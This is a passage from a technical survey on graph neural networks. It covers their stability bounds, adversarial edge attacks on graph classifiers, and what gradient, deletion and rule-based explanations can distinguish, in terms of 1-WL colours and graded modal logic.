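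Depth makes the problem worse. For sum-based networks with $K$ layers, Davidson and Dym prove that the exponent is at least $1+\frac{K+1}{2}$ with ReLU and at least $2^{K+1}$ with a smooth activation. With three layers these bounds are 3 and 16, so with a smooth activation, graphs at a distance of 0.1 can have outputs that differ by only about $10^{-16}$.

The proof uses pairs of trees that differ only in small numbers at their leaves. Three rounds of 1-WL separate the trees in each pair. Davidson and Dym trained networks to classify the trees, and GIN and GCN reached 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Their own network, SortMPNN, reached 100%. It projects the neighbours' vectors onto a line, sorts the resulting numbers and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list, instead of adding up the vectors themselves. It has an upper Lipschitz bound and, averaged over random weights, a lower bound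 with $\alpha = 1$.

Such pairs seem to matter little on common benchmarks. SortMPNN scored 91.0% on MUTAG and 83.6% on NCI1, compared with 89.4% and 82.7% for GIN. These gaps are smaller than the variation between test folds.

### Why normalisation limits growth

GCN divides messages by node degrees, but GraphConv does not. The effect is easy to calculate for a graph with 100 nodes in which every node has four neighbours and there are no triangles or four-node cycles. All features and weights are 1, and the readout is a sum. The table shows the output and how much it falls when one edge is deleted.

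| Layers | GraphConv output | Fall | GCN output | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 100 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 18 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 128 | 100 | 0.020 |

Each GraphConv layer multiplies the constant pattern by 5, and the effect of the deletion grows too. GCN's matrix has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so applying it repeatedly cannot enlarge a signal. GraphConv's output is larger than GCN's, but it also falls by a larger percentage. The deletion lowers it by 0.4%, 0.7% and 1.0% with one, two and three layers, while the fall for GCN stays at about 0.02%.

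The comparison favours GCN in two ways. With equal features, the larger coefficients on the surviving messages make up for most of the lost message. Training can also produce smaller weights for GraphConv or larger ones for GCN, which changes the absolute figures.

### Bounds for graph filters

For spectral networks, the usual approach bounds the change in a filter. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, start from a symmetric matrix $S$ for the graph, such as the adjacency matrix or a Laplacian, and a filter that multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $h(\lambda)$. They assume that $|h(\lambda)|\le 1$ and that $h$ has Lipschitz constant $C$. If the edited graph has the matrix $\hat S$, and $S-\hat S$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$ under the best matching of the nodes, the filter changes by at most

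$$C\,(1+\delta\sqrt N)\,\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. $N$ is the number of nodes, and $\delta$, which is at most 8, measures how much the eigenvectors of $S$ differ from those of the change.

The bound extends to networks with an activation after each filter, including GCN and ChebNet. With $L$ layers and $F$ features per layer, it grows by a factor of $L F^{L-1}$. Gama and colleagues acknowledge that this factor makes the bound quite loose.

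GraphConv with scalar weights also fits this form, with $S=A$ and $h(\lambda)=w_1+w_2\lambda$. But the example above has $h(4)=5$, which violates $|h(\lambda)|\le1$, so the theorem does not cover the growth in the table. Normalisation also matters if we measure the edit relative to the size of $S$, because the bound then contains the norm of $S$ as an extra factor. This norm is 4 for the adjacency matrix in the example, 1 for GCN's matrix and at most 2 for the normalised Laplacian.

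The bound depends on the order of the filter through $C$. The Chebyshev polynomial $T_k$ has slope $k^2$ at the right end of the interval from −1 to 1, so $C$ is 1, 4 and 9 for the terms $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$. The learned weights then scale these values. Vasileiou and colleagues summarise the bounds in this literature as growing at most linearly with the degree of the polynomial. This is true for a power $S^k$ if $S$ and $\hat S$ both have norm at most 1, because replacing $S$ by $\hat S$ one factor at a time takes $k$ steps, each of which changes the product by at most $\varepsilon$. It is not true for the Lipschitz constant of a single Chebyshev term, which grows quadratically with the degree.

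Vasileiou and colleagues also note that bounds for message-passing networks can grow exponentially with depth. They attribute the contrast mainly to the placement of the activations, because a ChebNet layer can take several steps before applying one. But the GraphConv outputs in the table grow exponentially without any activation, so the unnormalised sum is a separate cause.

The position of the edited edges matters too. *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) gives a bound that depends on the degrees of the endpoints and how close together the edited edges are. The normalised Laplacian shows why degrees matter. Deleting one edge from a regular graph without triangles changes this matrix by 0.57 in norm if all degrees are 2, 0.27 if they are 4 and 0.10 if they are 10. The adjacency matrix changes by 1 in norm in each case, which is not small,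 so the $O(\varepsilon^2)$ term in the bound of Gama and colleagues may matter when whole edges are deleted.

Edits also have a larger combined effect when they share a node. Deleting nine edges changes the adjacency matrix by 1 in spectral norm if no two of them share a node, and by 3 if they all meet at the same node.

### Attacks on trained classifiers

An adversarial attack searches for small edits that make a classifier fail, so it measures sensitivity close to the worst case. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) attacked graph classifiers by adding and deleting edges. Their method uses only the network's output probabilities. It chooses the next edit with a simple model that takes counts of 1-WL colours as inputs and is fitted to the results of earlier edits. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

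| Dataset | GCN before | GCN after | GIN before | GIN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 50.5 | 45.2 | 48.9 | 38.2 |
| PROTEINS | 71.7 | 10.8 | 70.5 | 10.7 |
| COLLAB | 79.7 | 35.4 | 80.8 | 57.3 |

Under attack, GIN lost more accuracy than GCN on IMDB-M and less on COLLAB, and both networks' accuracy fell sharply on PROTEINS. The attacker could change up to $0.03n^2$ node pairs in a graph with $n$ nodes. For a molecule with 25 nodes, that allows 18 changes, enough to remove most of its bonds. On PROTEINS, even random changes within this limit lowered accuracy to 19.5% for GCN and 23.2% for GIN, so the low accuracy under attack there is partly due to the large number of changes allowed.

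Wan and colleagues also attacked ChebyGIN, which combines Chebyshev filters with a GIN-style update. The network recognised handwritten digits from graphs of about 75 image patches, with edge weights that depend on the distance between patches. The attack swapped the weights of two edges that shared a node. A few swaps per image were enough to make a network with about 95% accuracy fail almost completely. The data and the type of edit differ from those in the table, so this result does not show that Chebyshev filters are more fragile than GCN or GIN.

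The successful edits often lay close together, as the bound of Kenlay and colleagues would suggest. In a test on a GCN that detects fake news from Twitter discussions, the attacker could add new accounts and connect them to existing ones. The added accounts attached to accounts at the edge of the graph, and almost never to the original tweet at its centre. This fits the idea that edits at low-degree nodes change a normalised filter more. Wan and colleagues add that an edit at a high-degree node spreads to more nodes, which can matter when the readout covers the whole graph.

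Arike's bachelor's thesis, *Beyond Spectral Graph Theory* (2024), connects stability with explanations. Arike counts how often each node or edge of a citation network appears in the explanations for all nodes, removes groups of elements with similar counts, and measures the change in output. For GCN and an attention-based network, Arike reports correlations between these counts and the effect of removal on stability. For a third network, whose polynomial filters resemble ChebNet's, the explainers did not converge on small subgraphs.

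None of these experiments compares GraphConv, GCN and ChebNet under equal conditions. The attack study comes closest, but it uses GIN instead of GraphConv and tests its Chebyshev network on a separate task.

### Whether distinguishing power costs stability

Greater distinguishing power doesn't necessarily mean larger output changes. Multiplying a network's final output by 0.001 makes its Lipschitz constant a thousand times smaller, but the network still distinguishes the same graphs. Whether the predicted label changes depends on the size of the output change relative to the predicted class's lead over the other classes.

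In some cases, though, the feature that adds power also adds sensitivity. ChebNet's advantage over 1-WL comes from using each graph's own $\lambda_{\max}$, which also lets a local edit affect the whole graph. In the earlier example of two separate triangles, deleting an edge from one changes the rescaled Laplacian of the other by 0.5 in norm. Setting $\lambda_{\max}$ to 2 for every graph removes both the advantage and this effect. Conversely, GCN with equal features and an average readout cannot tell the six-node ring from the prism, so its prediction does not change at all between them.

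Gama and colleagues find that linear filters trade stability against the power to isolate patterns, which is different from the power to separate graphs. If every edge weight grows by 10%, so does every eigenvalue of the unnormalised Laplacian $D-A$. On a six-node ring, the eigenvalue of the alternating pattern rises from 4 to 4.4, while that of the constant pattern stays at 0. A filter that isolates the alternating pattern has to be steep near 4, so a small change in the weights changes its output a lot. To be stable, a filter has to be nearly flat at large eigenvalues.

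Nonlinear activation functions can avoid this trade-off between stability and discrimination. ReLU turns the alternating values $1,-1,1,-1,1,-1$ into $1,0,1,0,1,0$, which is half the constant pattern plus half the alternating one. The next layer can detect the constant part with a filter that is steep only near 0. Gama and colleagues conclude that a network can be both stable and discriminative where a linear filter cannot.

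SortMPNN is further evidence against a general trade-off between distinguishing power and robustness. It can match the distinguishing power of 1-WL, and its output differences, averaged over random weights, are bounded above and below by multiples of the Tree Mover's Distance. In the attacks by Wan and colleagues, greater distinguishing power did not consistently reduce robustness either. GIN, which has more distinguishing power than GCN, was more robust than GCN on COLLAB but less robust on IMDB-M.

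## Which nodes, edges and edits an explanation can tell apart

A GraphConv network gives the same vector to all seven nodes of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate four-node ring. Whether an explainer can score the triangle's nodes or edges differently from the ring's depends on how it computes the scores. Gradients of a graph-level prediction must be equal at all seven nodes, but scores based on deleting nodes or edges can differ between the triangle and the ring.

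### Gradients of a graph-level prediction

In GraphConv, backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients) is itself message passing. Let $Z^{(t)}$ hold the values in layer $t$ before the activation, and let row $v$ of $G^{(t)}$ hold the derivative of the predicted score with respect to $h_v^{(t)}$. By the chain rule,

$$S^{(t)} = G^{(t)} \odot \sigma'(Z^{(t)}), \qquad G^{(t-1)} = S^{(t)}\,W_1^{(t)T} + A\,S^{(t)}\,W_2^{(t)T}.$$

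The second formula has the form of a GraphConv layer. It combines a node's own row of $S^{(t)}$ with the sum of its neighbours' rows.

**Proposition 6** (from Theorem 1 and the chain rule). If two nodes have the same colour after $2L$ rounds of 1-WL, then the output of a GraphConv network with $L$ layers and a sum readout has the same gradient with respect to each node's features.

Because the readout sums the final vectors, all rows of $G^{(L)}$ are equal. Row $v$ of $Z^{(t)}$ depends only on the colour of $v$ after $t$ rounds, so row $v$ of $S^{(L)}$ depends only on its colour after $L$ rounds. Each backward step adds the neighbours' rows, so the colour needs one more round to determine the result. After $L$ steps, row $v$ of the gradient depends only on the colour of $v$ after $2L$ rounds.

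The extra rounds can separate nodes that have the same vector. In a path of six nodes, with one sigmoid layer and all features and weights equal to 1, the two nodes next to the ends have the same vector as the two in the centre, because all four have degree 2. The gradient is 0.195 for the nodes next to the ends and 0.136 for the central ones, because only the former have a neighbour of degree 1. The second round of 1-WL also separates the two pairs.

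An explainer can score the edge from $u$ to $v$ by multiplying its message by a factor in every layer and taking the derivative with respect to that factor. This score also depends only on the colours of $u$ and $v$, so all seven edges in the triangle beside the ring get the same score. Integrated gradients also gives them equal scores if all the factors increase together, because the graph keeps its colour classes at every stage.

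In *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) tested such ties on a three-layer GCN trained on MUTAG. They compared 731 pairs of atoms swapped by a symmetry of the molecule with 325 pairs whose atoms have the same colour after three rounds but are not swapped by any symmetry. Saliency, which uses the plain gradient, gave both atoms the same score in all of the symmetric pairs and in 57.9% of the others. Integrated gradients did so in 100% and 20.0%, respectively.

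They conclude that a bound on expressive power alone supports no claim about explanations. This is too strong for gradients of a graph-level prediction. If the colours start from the node degrees, as they did here, three rounds are enough to bound the vectors of a three-layer network, but bounding the gradients takes more rounds. The argument for Proposition 6 also works for GCN once the colours have stopped splitting, so the pairs with unequal scores must get different colours in some later round.

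When the prediction is about a single node, its gradients can differ between the triangle and the ring, because the backward pass starts from that node alone, as if it had its own colour. Take three GraphConv layers with ReLU, no biases, and all features and weights equal to 1. Every node in both graphs gets the value 27. For a triangle node, the derivatives of this value with respect to the three nodes' features are all 9. For a ring node, they are 7 for the node itself, 7 for each neighbour and 6 for the opposite node.

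The computation trees are the same, so the values agree. The derivatives still differ, because each one sums the contributions of all copies of a node in the tree, and the explainer uses the original graph to determine which copies are of the same node.

### Ties between interchangeable parts

Renumbering the nodes of a graph doesn't change a message-passing network's prediction, so it should change an explanation only by moving each score along with its node. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, call this property equivariance. If $g$ is a renumbering, $x$ the input and $e$ the explainer, it requires

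$$e(gx) = g\,e(x).$$

An explanation that lists the most influential training molecules should not change at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar call that invariance.

They prove that gradient and perturbation methods are equivariant under renumbering if the baseline, the values that stand in for removed features, is the same for all nodes. They also measured the average cosine similarity between the explanation of a renumbered graph and the renumbered explanation of the original graph. One test case was a GraphConv network trained on Mutagenicity, with 433 molecules and 50 random renumberings of each. Across their datasets, the methods that were not equivariant included Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, which use random baselines.

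A symmetry of a graph $x$ is a renumbering $g$ of its nodes that leaves the graph unchanged, so $gx = x$. Equivariance then gives $e(x) = g\,e(x)$, so nodes that the symmetry exchanges have equal scores. This holds for deletion scores as well as gradients, because deleting either node leaves the same graph up to numbering.

An explainer that reports only the top few edges can omit one of two symmetric parts of a molecule. In 25 MUTAG molecules, a symmetry exchanges two nitro groups. Xu, Tao and Tan found that integrated gradients gave both groups exactly the same total score, but in 6 of the 25 molecules the top ten edges included only one group. In those six, swapping the groups in the explanation left the network's output unchanged, up to rounding error. The order in which the software stored the edges determined which group appeared. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the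 share of molecules with only one group shown is wide, from 11.5% to 43.4%.

GNNExplainer can give interchangeable parts of a graph different scores, because its optimisation may end at an asymmetric mask. In one molecule, it gave two interchangeable nitro groups scores of 3.515 and 1.198.

Symmetric inputs are common. In Mutagenicity, 93.4% of the molecules have at least one symmetry. Synthetic benchmarks can hide the problem. BA-2Motifs, for example, attaches either a five-node ring or a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) to a random graph. The house has a mirror symmetry, but the usual generator breaks this symmetry by attaching the house at a corner that the mirror swaps with another. Xu, Tao and Tan found no symmetric graphs in the house class.

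One suggestion is to report whole groups of interchangeable edges, which added an average of 0.43 edges per explanation on MUTAG. Repeating the explainer and checking that it returns the same edges is no substitute, because software that always breaks ties by storage order will return the same edges every time.

Their remedy still misses some ties. In the triangle beside the ring, the symmetries can swap the three triangle edges with each other and the four ring edges with each other, but never a triangle edge with a ring edge. A report of three edges could therefore be the whole triangle and still pass the check for split groups. But all seven edges have equal gradients, so only the tie-breaking rule would have picked the triangle. For a graph-level gradient in GraphConv, grouping edges by the final 1-WL colours of their endpoints is safer, and here it puts all seven edges in one group.

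### Deleting a node from the triangle or the ring

Deletion scores can distinguish the triangle from the ring. The table is for the same three-layer network with a sum readout, which outputs 189 for the intact graph.

| Quantity | Triangle node | Ring node |
|---|---|---|
| The node's own value | 27 | 27 |
| Gradient of the graph-level output | 27 | 27 |
| Derivative of the node's value by its own feature | 9 | 7 |
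| Output after deleting the node | 124 | 122 |
| Deletion score | 65 | 67 |

Deleting a triangle node leaves a single edge and the ring, while deleting a ring node leaves the triangle and a three-node path. Both remaining graphs have two nodes of degree 1 and four of degree 2, so 1-WL needs a second round to separate them. That round succeeds because the nodes of degree 1 have neighbours of degree 1 in the first graph and of degree 2 in the second.

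These scores are correct for a user who wants to know what would happen without a node, since the network does output 124 and 122 for the two edited graphs. They are misleading as an explanation of the intact graph's output. They suggest that a ring node contributes slightly more than a triangle node, but the network computed exactly the same numbers at both.

Replacing the whole graph with a seven-node ring leaves the output at 189 and every node's value after the last layer at 27, as would any 2-regular graph with seven nodes. The deletion score is now 67 at every node, so three of the scores have changed even though the prediction and the node vectors have not. The deletion scores depend on differences between the edited graphs, and those differences played no part in the original computation.

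Deleting nodes is also a known way to make networks more powerful. *Reconstruction for Powerful Graph Representations* (Cotta, Morris and Ribeiro, 2021) studies networks that process many subgraphs of the input, each with some nodes missing, and combine the results. An explainer that deletes nodes one at a time runs the network on a similar collection of subgraphs. By deleting nodes, the explainer can therefore produce a list of scores that separates structures a single run of the network cannot.

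Deleting a node can also remove a distinction that 1-WL makes. Cotta and colleagues describe a graph with two separate five-node rings and a hub connected to every node in one of them. 1-WL identifies this graph. Deleting the hub leaves two five-node rings, which 1-WL cannot tell from a single ten-node ring.

A deletion score is therefore best stated as a comparison of two graphs, for example "removing this node lowers the output by 65". The stronger claim, that the network relied on the triangle, would hold only if the network's output changed when the triangle was absent and the colours stayed the same, and no choice of weights makes GraphConv do that.

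### What higher derivatives add

The difference between gradients and deletion comes from the size of the change. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change at one node, which a sum readout adds up over the whole graph. Even second derivatives can distinguish nodes whose gradients must be equal.

Take two GraphConv layers with all features and weights equal to 1, no activation in the first layer and a smooth activation $\varphi$ in the second. Every node has the value 9 before $\varphi$. Raising one triangle node's feature by a small amount $\delta$ raises these values by $3\delta$ at each of three nodes. For a ring node, the increases are $3\delta$ at the node itself and $2\delta$ at each of the other three. Both sets of increases add up to $9\delta$, so the first derivative of the output is $9\varphi'(9)$ for all seven nodes. The second derivative depends on the squares:

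$$\text{triangle: } (3^2+3^2+3^2)\,\varphi''(9) = 27\,\varphi''(9), \qquad \text{ring: } (3^2+2^2+2^2+2^2)\,\varphi''(9) = 21\,\varphi''(9).$$

An explainer that uses curvature could therefore tell the triangle from the ring in a graph-level prediction, unless $\varphi''(9)$ is zero. Setting a node's feature to zero can also tell them apart, because with a smooth activation the effect of a finite change depends on derivatives of every order.

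*On the Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives* (Eitan, Eliasof and colleagues, 2025) builds an architecture that uses this effect. Its opening example is a network that computes $A^3X$. The derivative of node $v$'s output with respect to its own feature is $(A^3)_{vv}$, the number of three-step walks from $v$ back to $v$. Adding these numbers over all nodes and dividing by 6 gives the number of triangles. For the triangle beside the ring, the derivative is 2 at each of the triangle's three nodes and 0 at each of the ring's four, so the count is 1.

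Their full model, HOD-GNN, has a message-passing network whose derivatives serve as inputs to a second network. With derivatives that involve up to $k$ different nodes at once, they prove that it can distinguish some graphs that folklore $k$-WL cannot. The proof compares derivatives with node marks. Let $f_v(x)$ be the output when node $v$ has an extra feature of size $x$ and all other nodes have 0 there. If the activation equals its Taylor series everywhere,

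$$f_v(1) = \sum_{\alpha=0}^{\infty} \frac{f_v^{(\alpha)}(0)}{\alpha!},$$

so finitely many derivatives approximate the output with $v$ marked as closely as one likes. Networks that process a separately marked copy of the graph for each node can exceed 1-WL, and the derivatives carry the same information.

A second theorem shows that HOD-GNN is strictly more powerful than message passing with random-walk features, even when it uses only first derivatives and ReLU. Random-walk features give, for each node, the probability that a random walk starting there returns after a fixed number of steps.

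Neither theorem conflicts with Proposition 6, which concerns the first derivative of a single number for the whole graph. The proof of the first theorem uses derivatives of individual nodes' final vectors, as does the reconstruction of random-walk features in the proof of the second. The theorems show that derivatives can contain structural information that the original network's output does not, but they do not establish whether an explanation is correct.

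That information can be useful for prediction. On ZINC, a benchmark for predicting a property of molecules, HOD-GNN had a mean absolute error of 0.067 and GIN had 0.163. In tests of counting small patterns, results improved as Eitan and colleagues raised the order of the derivatives to four, then levelled off.

### Edits that can never change the prediction

Deleting one edge from each of two triangles and adding two edges between the loose ends turns them into a six-node ring. These four edits remove both triangles, but they cannot change a GraphConv network's prediction, whatever its weights. The same is true of any edit that swaps the ends of two edges with matching colours.

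**Proposition 7** (from Theorem 1). Let $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ be edges between four different nodes. Suppose $a$ and $c$ have the same final 1-WL colour, and so do $b$ and $d$. If $\{a,d\}$ and $\{c,b\}$ are not already edges, replacing $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ with them gives a graph that 1-WL cannot distinguish from the original.

The swap replaces $a$'s neighbour $b$ with $d$, which has the same colour. The other three nodes in the swap also exchange one neighbour for another of the same colour, and no other node's neighbours change. Every node therefore keeps the same number of neighbours of each final colour. Since the final colours determine those of every earlier round, 1-WL assigns each node the same colour as before in every round. By Theorem 1, the vectors also stay the same.

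A single swap of this kind turns decalin into bicyclopentyl. It cuts one bond at each of the two carbons that the rings share, cutting a different ring each time, and then bonds each of these carbons to the atom that the other was cut from. The two molecules have different carbon skeletons, but a GraphConv network gives the same output for both, so the edit cannot serve as a counterfactual explanation.

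By Theorem 3, GCN has the same limitation, and so does ChebNet with $\lambda_{\max}$ set to 2. If ChebNet instead uses each graph's own $\lambda_{\max}$, the swap in decalin can change its prediction.

Deletion-only explainers such as CF-GNNExplainer never propose such an edit. Deletion alone reduces the number of edges, and 1-WL detects this in its first round. For some GraphConv weights, every deletion therefore changes the output, though this may not hold for a particular trained network. A method that also adds edges can waste time on swaps, but it can rule them out by computing the colours once, without running the network.

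If a swap leaves the label unchanged, that also isn't evidence about what the network learned in training, because an untrained network's label wouldn't change either. No GraphConv network's prediction depends on whether the graph has two triangles or one ring.

This becomes a practical error if the correct label depends on the difference. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines an adversarial example for pattern counting as an edited graph on which the model's rounded count is wrong, although it was right on the original. Any GraphConv network that correctly counts two triangles still outputs 2 after the swap, although the true count is now 0. The swap should be a counterfactual, but it isn't one for this model because the architecture can't distinguish the two graphs.

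### What a highlighted ring stands for

An explanatory subgraph has the same ambiguity. If the six-node ring on its own gets the same prediction as the full input, then two triangles on their own do too, so the subgraph stands for every graph with the same colour counts. Papp and Wattenhofer (2022), in *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions*, give a pair of graphs with two kinds of node, where only one graph contains a triangle. Matching nodes in the two graphs always have the same vector, so a highlighted triangle cannot distinguish its nodes from the matching nodes in the other graph.

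Benzene and cyclooctatetraene, a ring of eight carbons that is not aromatic, are a chemical example. If the graphs include hydrogen atoms but not bond types, each carbon in either molecule has two carbon neighbours and one hydrogen. GraphConv therefore gives every carbon in both molecules the same vector, and likewise every hydrogen. An average readout cannot distinguish the molecules. A sum readout can, but only because cyclooctatetraene has more atoms. It could not distinguish four benzene molecules from three of cyclooctatetraene, since both sets have 24 carbons and 24 hydrogens.

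If an explainer highlights a benzene ring, the network may therefore be responding to carbons with these neighbours, regardless of ring size. Labelling the bonds in benzene as aromatic would let the network distinguish the two molecules, but it could then respond to the label alone.

Xu, Tao and Tan tested whether bond types help a network separate pairs of atoms that a symmetry exchanges only when bond types are ignored, such as the two oxygens of a nitro group drawn with one single and one double bond. A GCN without bond types could not separate any of these pairs. A GIN variant that reads bond types separated 99.7% of them on MUTAG but only 13.9% on Mutagenicity. With all bond features set to a constant, the same variant separated none on MUTAG. Bond types therefore make the distinction possible, but a network may not learn to use them.

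In BA-2Motifs, a network may be able to classify the graphs by counting edges, without detecting the motif. The house has six edges and the five-node ring has five. If the random parts all have the same number of edges, and the generator attaches each motif in the same way, every graph with a house has exactly one more edge than every graph with a ring. A single GraphConv layer with $W_1=0$ and $W_2=1$ then separates the classes perfectly, because its sum readout is twice the number of edges. Deleting any edge lowers this output by 2, whether or not the edge belongs to the house, so an explainer that returned the house would be wrong about this network despite getting a perfect score on the benchmark.

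Trained networks may rely on quantities as simple as walk counts. In *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?*, Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis (2024) study networks in which all nodes start with the feature 1. They prove that, in a GIN with $\epsilon=0$ and no biases, the distance between two nodes' vectors after $k$ layers is at most a constant times the difference between their numbers of $k$-step walks, where a step may also stay at the same node. For GCN, the bound uses a weighted sum over walks, and each walk's weight depends on the degrees of the nodes along it.

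The bound means that two nodes with the same number of walks have the same vector, even if 1-WL separates them. The centre of a three-node path and a leaf of a four-armed star both have seven two-step walks, so such a GIN gives them the same vector after two layers, although their degrees are 2 and 1. GraphConv has the same limitation if it has no biases and $W_1=W_2$, but using different weights for a node and its neighbours can avoid it.

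Nikolentzos and colleagues trained GIN and GCN on IMDB-BINARY and ENZYMES and compared distances between third-layer vectors with differences in walk counts. The correlation was perfect for GCN and for GIN without biases, and 0.99 for GIN with biases. The biases could have made GIN's vectors encode more than the number of walks, but the 0.99 correlation suggests that they had little influence after training.

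This also affects how to read deletion scores, because a high score can mean that many walks pass through a node rather than that the node belongs to a meaningful motif. On ENZYMES, Nikolentzos and colleagues removed nodes near a chosen node and found that the chosen node's vector changed most when that node lost the most walks. In a constructed graph, removing a node that connected two parts reduced the number of six-step walks starting at the chosen node from 603 to 64. In untrained six-layer GINs, the chosen node's vector then changed by 0.0162 on average, against 0.0026 when they removed a less central node. The scores of 65 for the triangle and 67 for the ring are the numbers of three-step walks that visit the deleted node.

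The bounds also cover unequal features, but only if all feature vectors point in the same direction, as node degrees do. Atom types are usually encoded as vectors with a separate entry for each element, so the bounds do not cover networks that take atom types as input.

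## Explanations as computation trees and logical rules

At each atom of a six-membered carbon ring, a three-layer GraphConv network receives only a computation tree with 15 vertices, in which every vertex above the bottom level has two children. A triangle produces the same tree at each of its nodes, so computation trees cannot support the explanation that the network recognised a six-membered ring. Explanations can also be written as logical formulas, because there is a logic in which the truth of a formula at a node depends only on that node's computation tree.

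### How GraphTrail builds a rule

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPHTRAIL*, explain a trained graph classifier with one Boolean formula per class. Their method has five steps.

1. *Collect the trees.* For a network with $L$ layers, list the computation tree of height $L$ for every node in the dataset and keep one copy of each distinct tree. There are at most as many trees as nodes, whereas a single graph with $n$ nodes can have $2^n$ subgraphs.
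2. *Count them.* Replace each graph by a list of how often each tree occurs in it.
3. *Score them.* Compute a Shapley value for each tree, which measures its average contribution to the network's performance.
4. *Fit a formula.* Take the $k$ trees with the highest scores and search for a short formula that reproduces the network's predictions, using "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or".
5. *Draw the result.* Replace each tree in the formula by the neighbourhood that most often produces it in the data.

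With one layer and no node features, the four-node path and the three-armed star together contain three distinct computation trees, whose roots have one, two or three children. In that order, the tree counts are $(2,2,0)$ for the path and $(3,0,1)$ for the star. The formula "some root has three children" is true for the star and false for the path.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the $m$ distinct trees. The value of tree $i$ is

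$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\big],$$

where $V(S)$ measures how well the network predicts when its readout includes only nodes whose trees belong to $S$. Suppose there are two trees, and $V$ is $-1.4$ with neither, $-1.2$ with the first alone, $-0.6$ with the second alone and $-0.2$ with both. The first tree adds 0.2 if it enters first and 0.4 if it enters second, so its value is 0.3. The second adds 0.8 or 1.0, so its value is 0.9. With many trees there are too many subsets to try, so GraphTrail samples them.

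Leaving a tree out of $S$ removes the final vectors of its nodes from the readout but keeps the messages those nodes sent to their neighbours. The score therefore doesn't measure the effect of deleting the tree from the graph or of suppressing its messages. $V$ is the log-probability of the *true* labels, not of the network's own predictions, so a tree that leads the network to misclassify graphs gets a low score. Such a tree may be left out of the formula, although a description of the network's behaviour would need it.

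GraphTrail saves time by computing one vector per tree and reusing it for every node with that tree. This works for GraphConv and GIN but not for GCN, which can give different vectors to nodes with the same tree. By Theorem 3, using trees one level taller would fix this. Armgaan and colleagues include GCN in their experiments, but their proof relies on the 1-WL bound without the extra round.

### GraphTrail's fidelity

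Armgaan and colleagues define fidelity as the share of test graphs for which the formula gives the same label as the network. They compare GraphTrail with GLGExplainer, which builds its formulas from clusters of explanatory subgraphs. The networks have three layers and use either GIN or the attention-based GAT. The table gives the fidelity of each method in per cent, and includes a version of GraphTrail that picks its trees at random.

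| Dataset | Graphs | Network | GraphTrail | Random trees | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 1,000 | GIN | 87 | 54 | 48 |
| MUTAG | 188 | GAT | 82 | 68 | 74 |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | GAT | 72 | 55 | 62 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | GIN | 72 | 54 | 57 |

Choosing trees by Shapley value helps. But on the two large molecular datasets, GraphTrail's formula still predicts a different class from the network for 28% of the test graphs, even though there are only two classes.

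High fidelity can also be uninformative. For a GAT on BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail reached 100% fidelity and GLGExplainer 93%, but the network's accuracy was only 50%. This suggests that the network gave almost every graph the same label, and a formula that is always true would match such a network almost perfectly.

GraphTrail's rules for the two molecular datasets look sensible to a chemist. On MUTAG they include rings and the nitro group. On Mutagenicity they cover six of eight substructures that toxicologists associate with mutagens, though two of the six appear only as fragments that one could extend to the full substructure. In BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to the positive class if it contains exactly two of three motifs (a house, a grid and a wheel). GraphTrail found the house and the grid but did not recover the whole rule.

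The last step of the method removes some of its advantage. Armgaan and colleagues point out that one can replace any subgraph in the formula with another that has the same computation trees without changing the fidelity. The formulas also record only whether a tree is present, not how many times it occurs, so they cannot distinguish benzene from cyclooctatetraene, although GraphConv with a sum readout can.

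*LogicXGNN* (2025), a newer rule extractor, reports that GraphTrail's rules change between runs and can be trivial or chemically invalid even when their fidelity is good. It attributes this to measuring fidelity on abstract concepts rather than on the subgraphs that users see. It therefore builds its predicates from the message-passing structure and measures fidelity on those subgraphs. The choice makes a large difference for GLGExplainer, whose fidelity on BAMultiShapes fell from 48% to 0% when Armgaan and colleagues replaced each of its clusters with a representative subgraph and searched for that subgraph in the input.

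### The logic of message passing

First-order logic builds statements from basic facts, such as "$x$ is red" or "$x$ and $y$ share an edge", using "and", "or", "not", "for some node" and "for every node". Graded modal logic is a fragment of it that can only look from a node to its neighbours. Its formulas start from colours, such as $\mathrm{Red}(x)$, and combine existing formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$ in three ways:

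$$\neg\varphi(x), \qquad \varphi(x)\wedge\psi(x), \qquad \exists^{\ge N} y\,\big(E(x,y)\wedge\varphi(y)\big).$$

The last one means that at least $N$ neighbours of $x$ satisfy $\varphi$. For example, with $N=2$ and $\varphi = \mathrm{Red}$, it means that $x$ has at least two red neighbours.

**Theorem 8** (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, 2020). Let $P$ be a node property expressible in first-order logic. Some message-passing network decides $P$ at every node of every graph if and only if $P$ is expressible in graded modal logic.

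For the "if" direction, Barceló and colleagues turn a formula directly into GraphConv weights. Each entry of the node vector represents one part of the formula and is 1 if that part is true at the node and 0 otherwise. The activation is the truncated ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1.

Take the property "is a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours", which picks out the nitrogen of a nitro group. It has four parts:

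1. $x$ is a nitrogen,
2. $x$ is an oxygen,
3. at least two neighbours of $x$ satisfy part 2,
4. parts 1 and 3 both hold.

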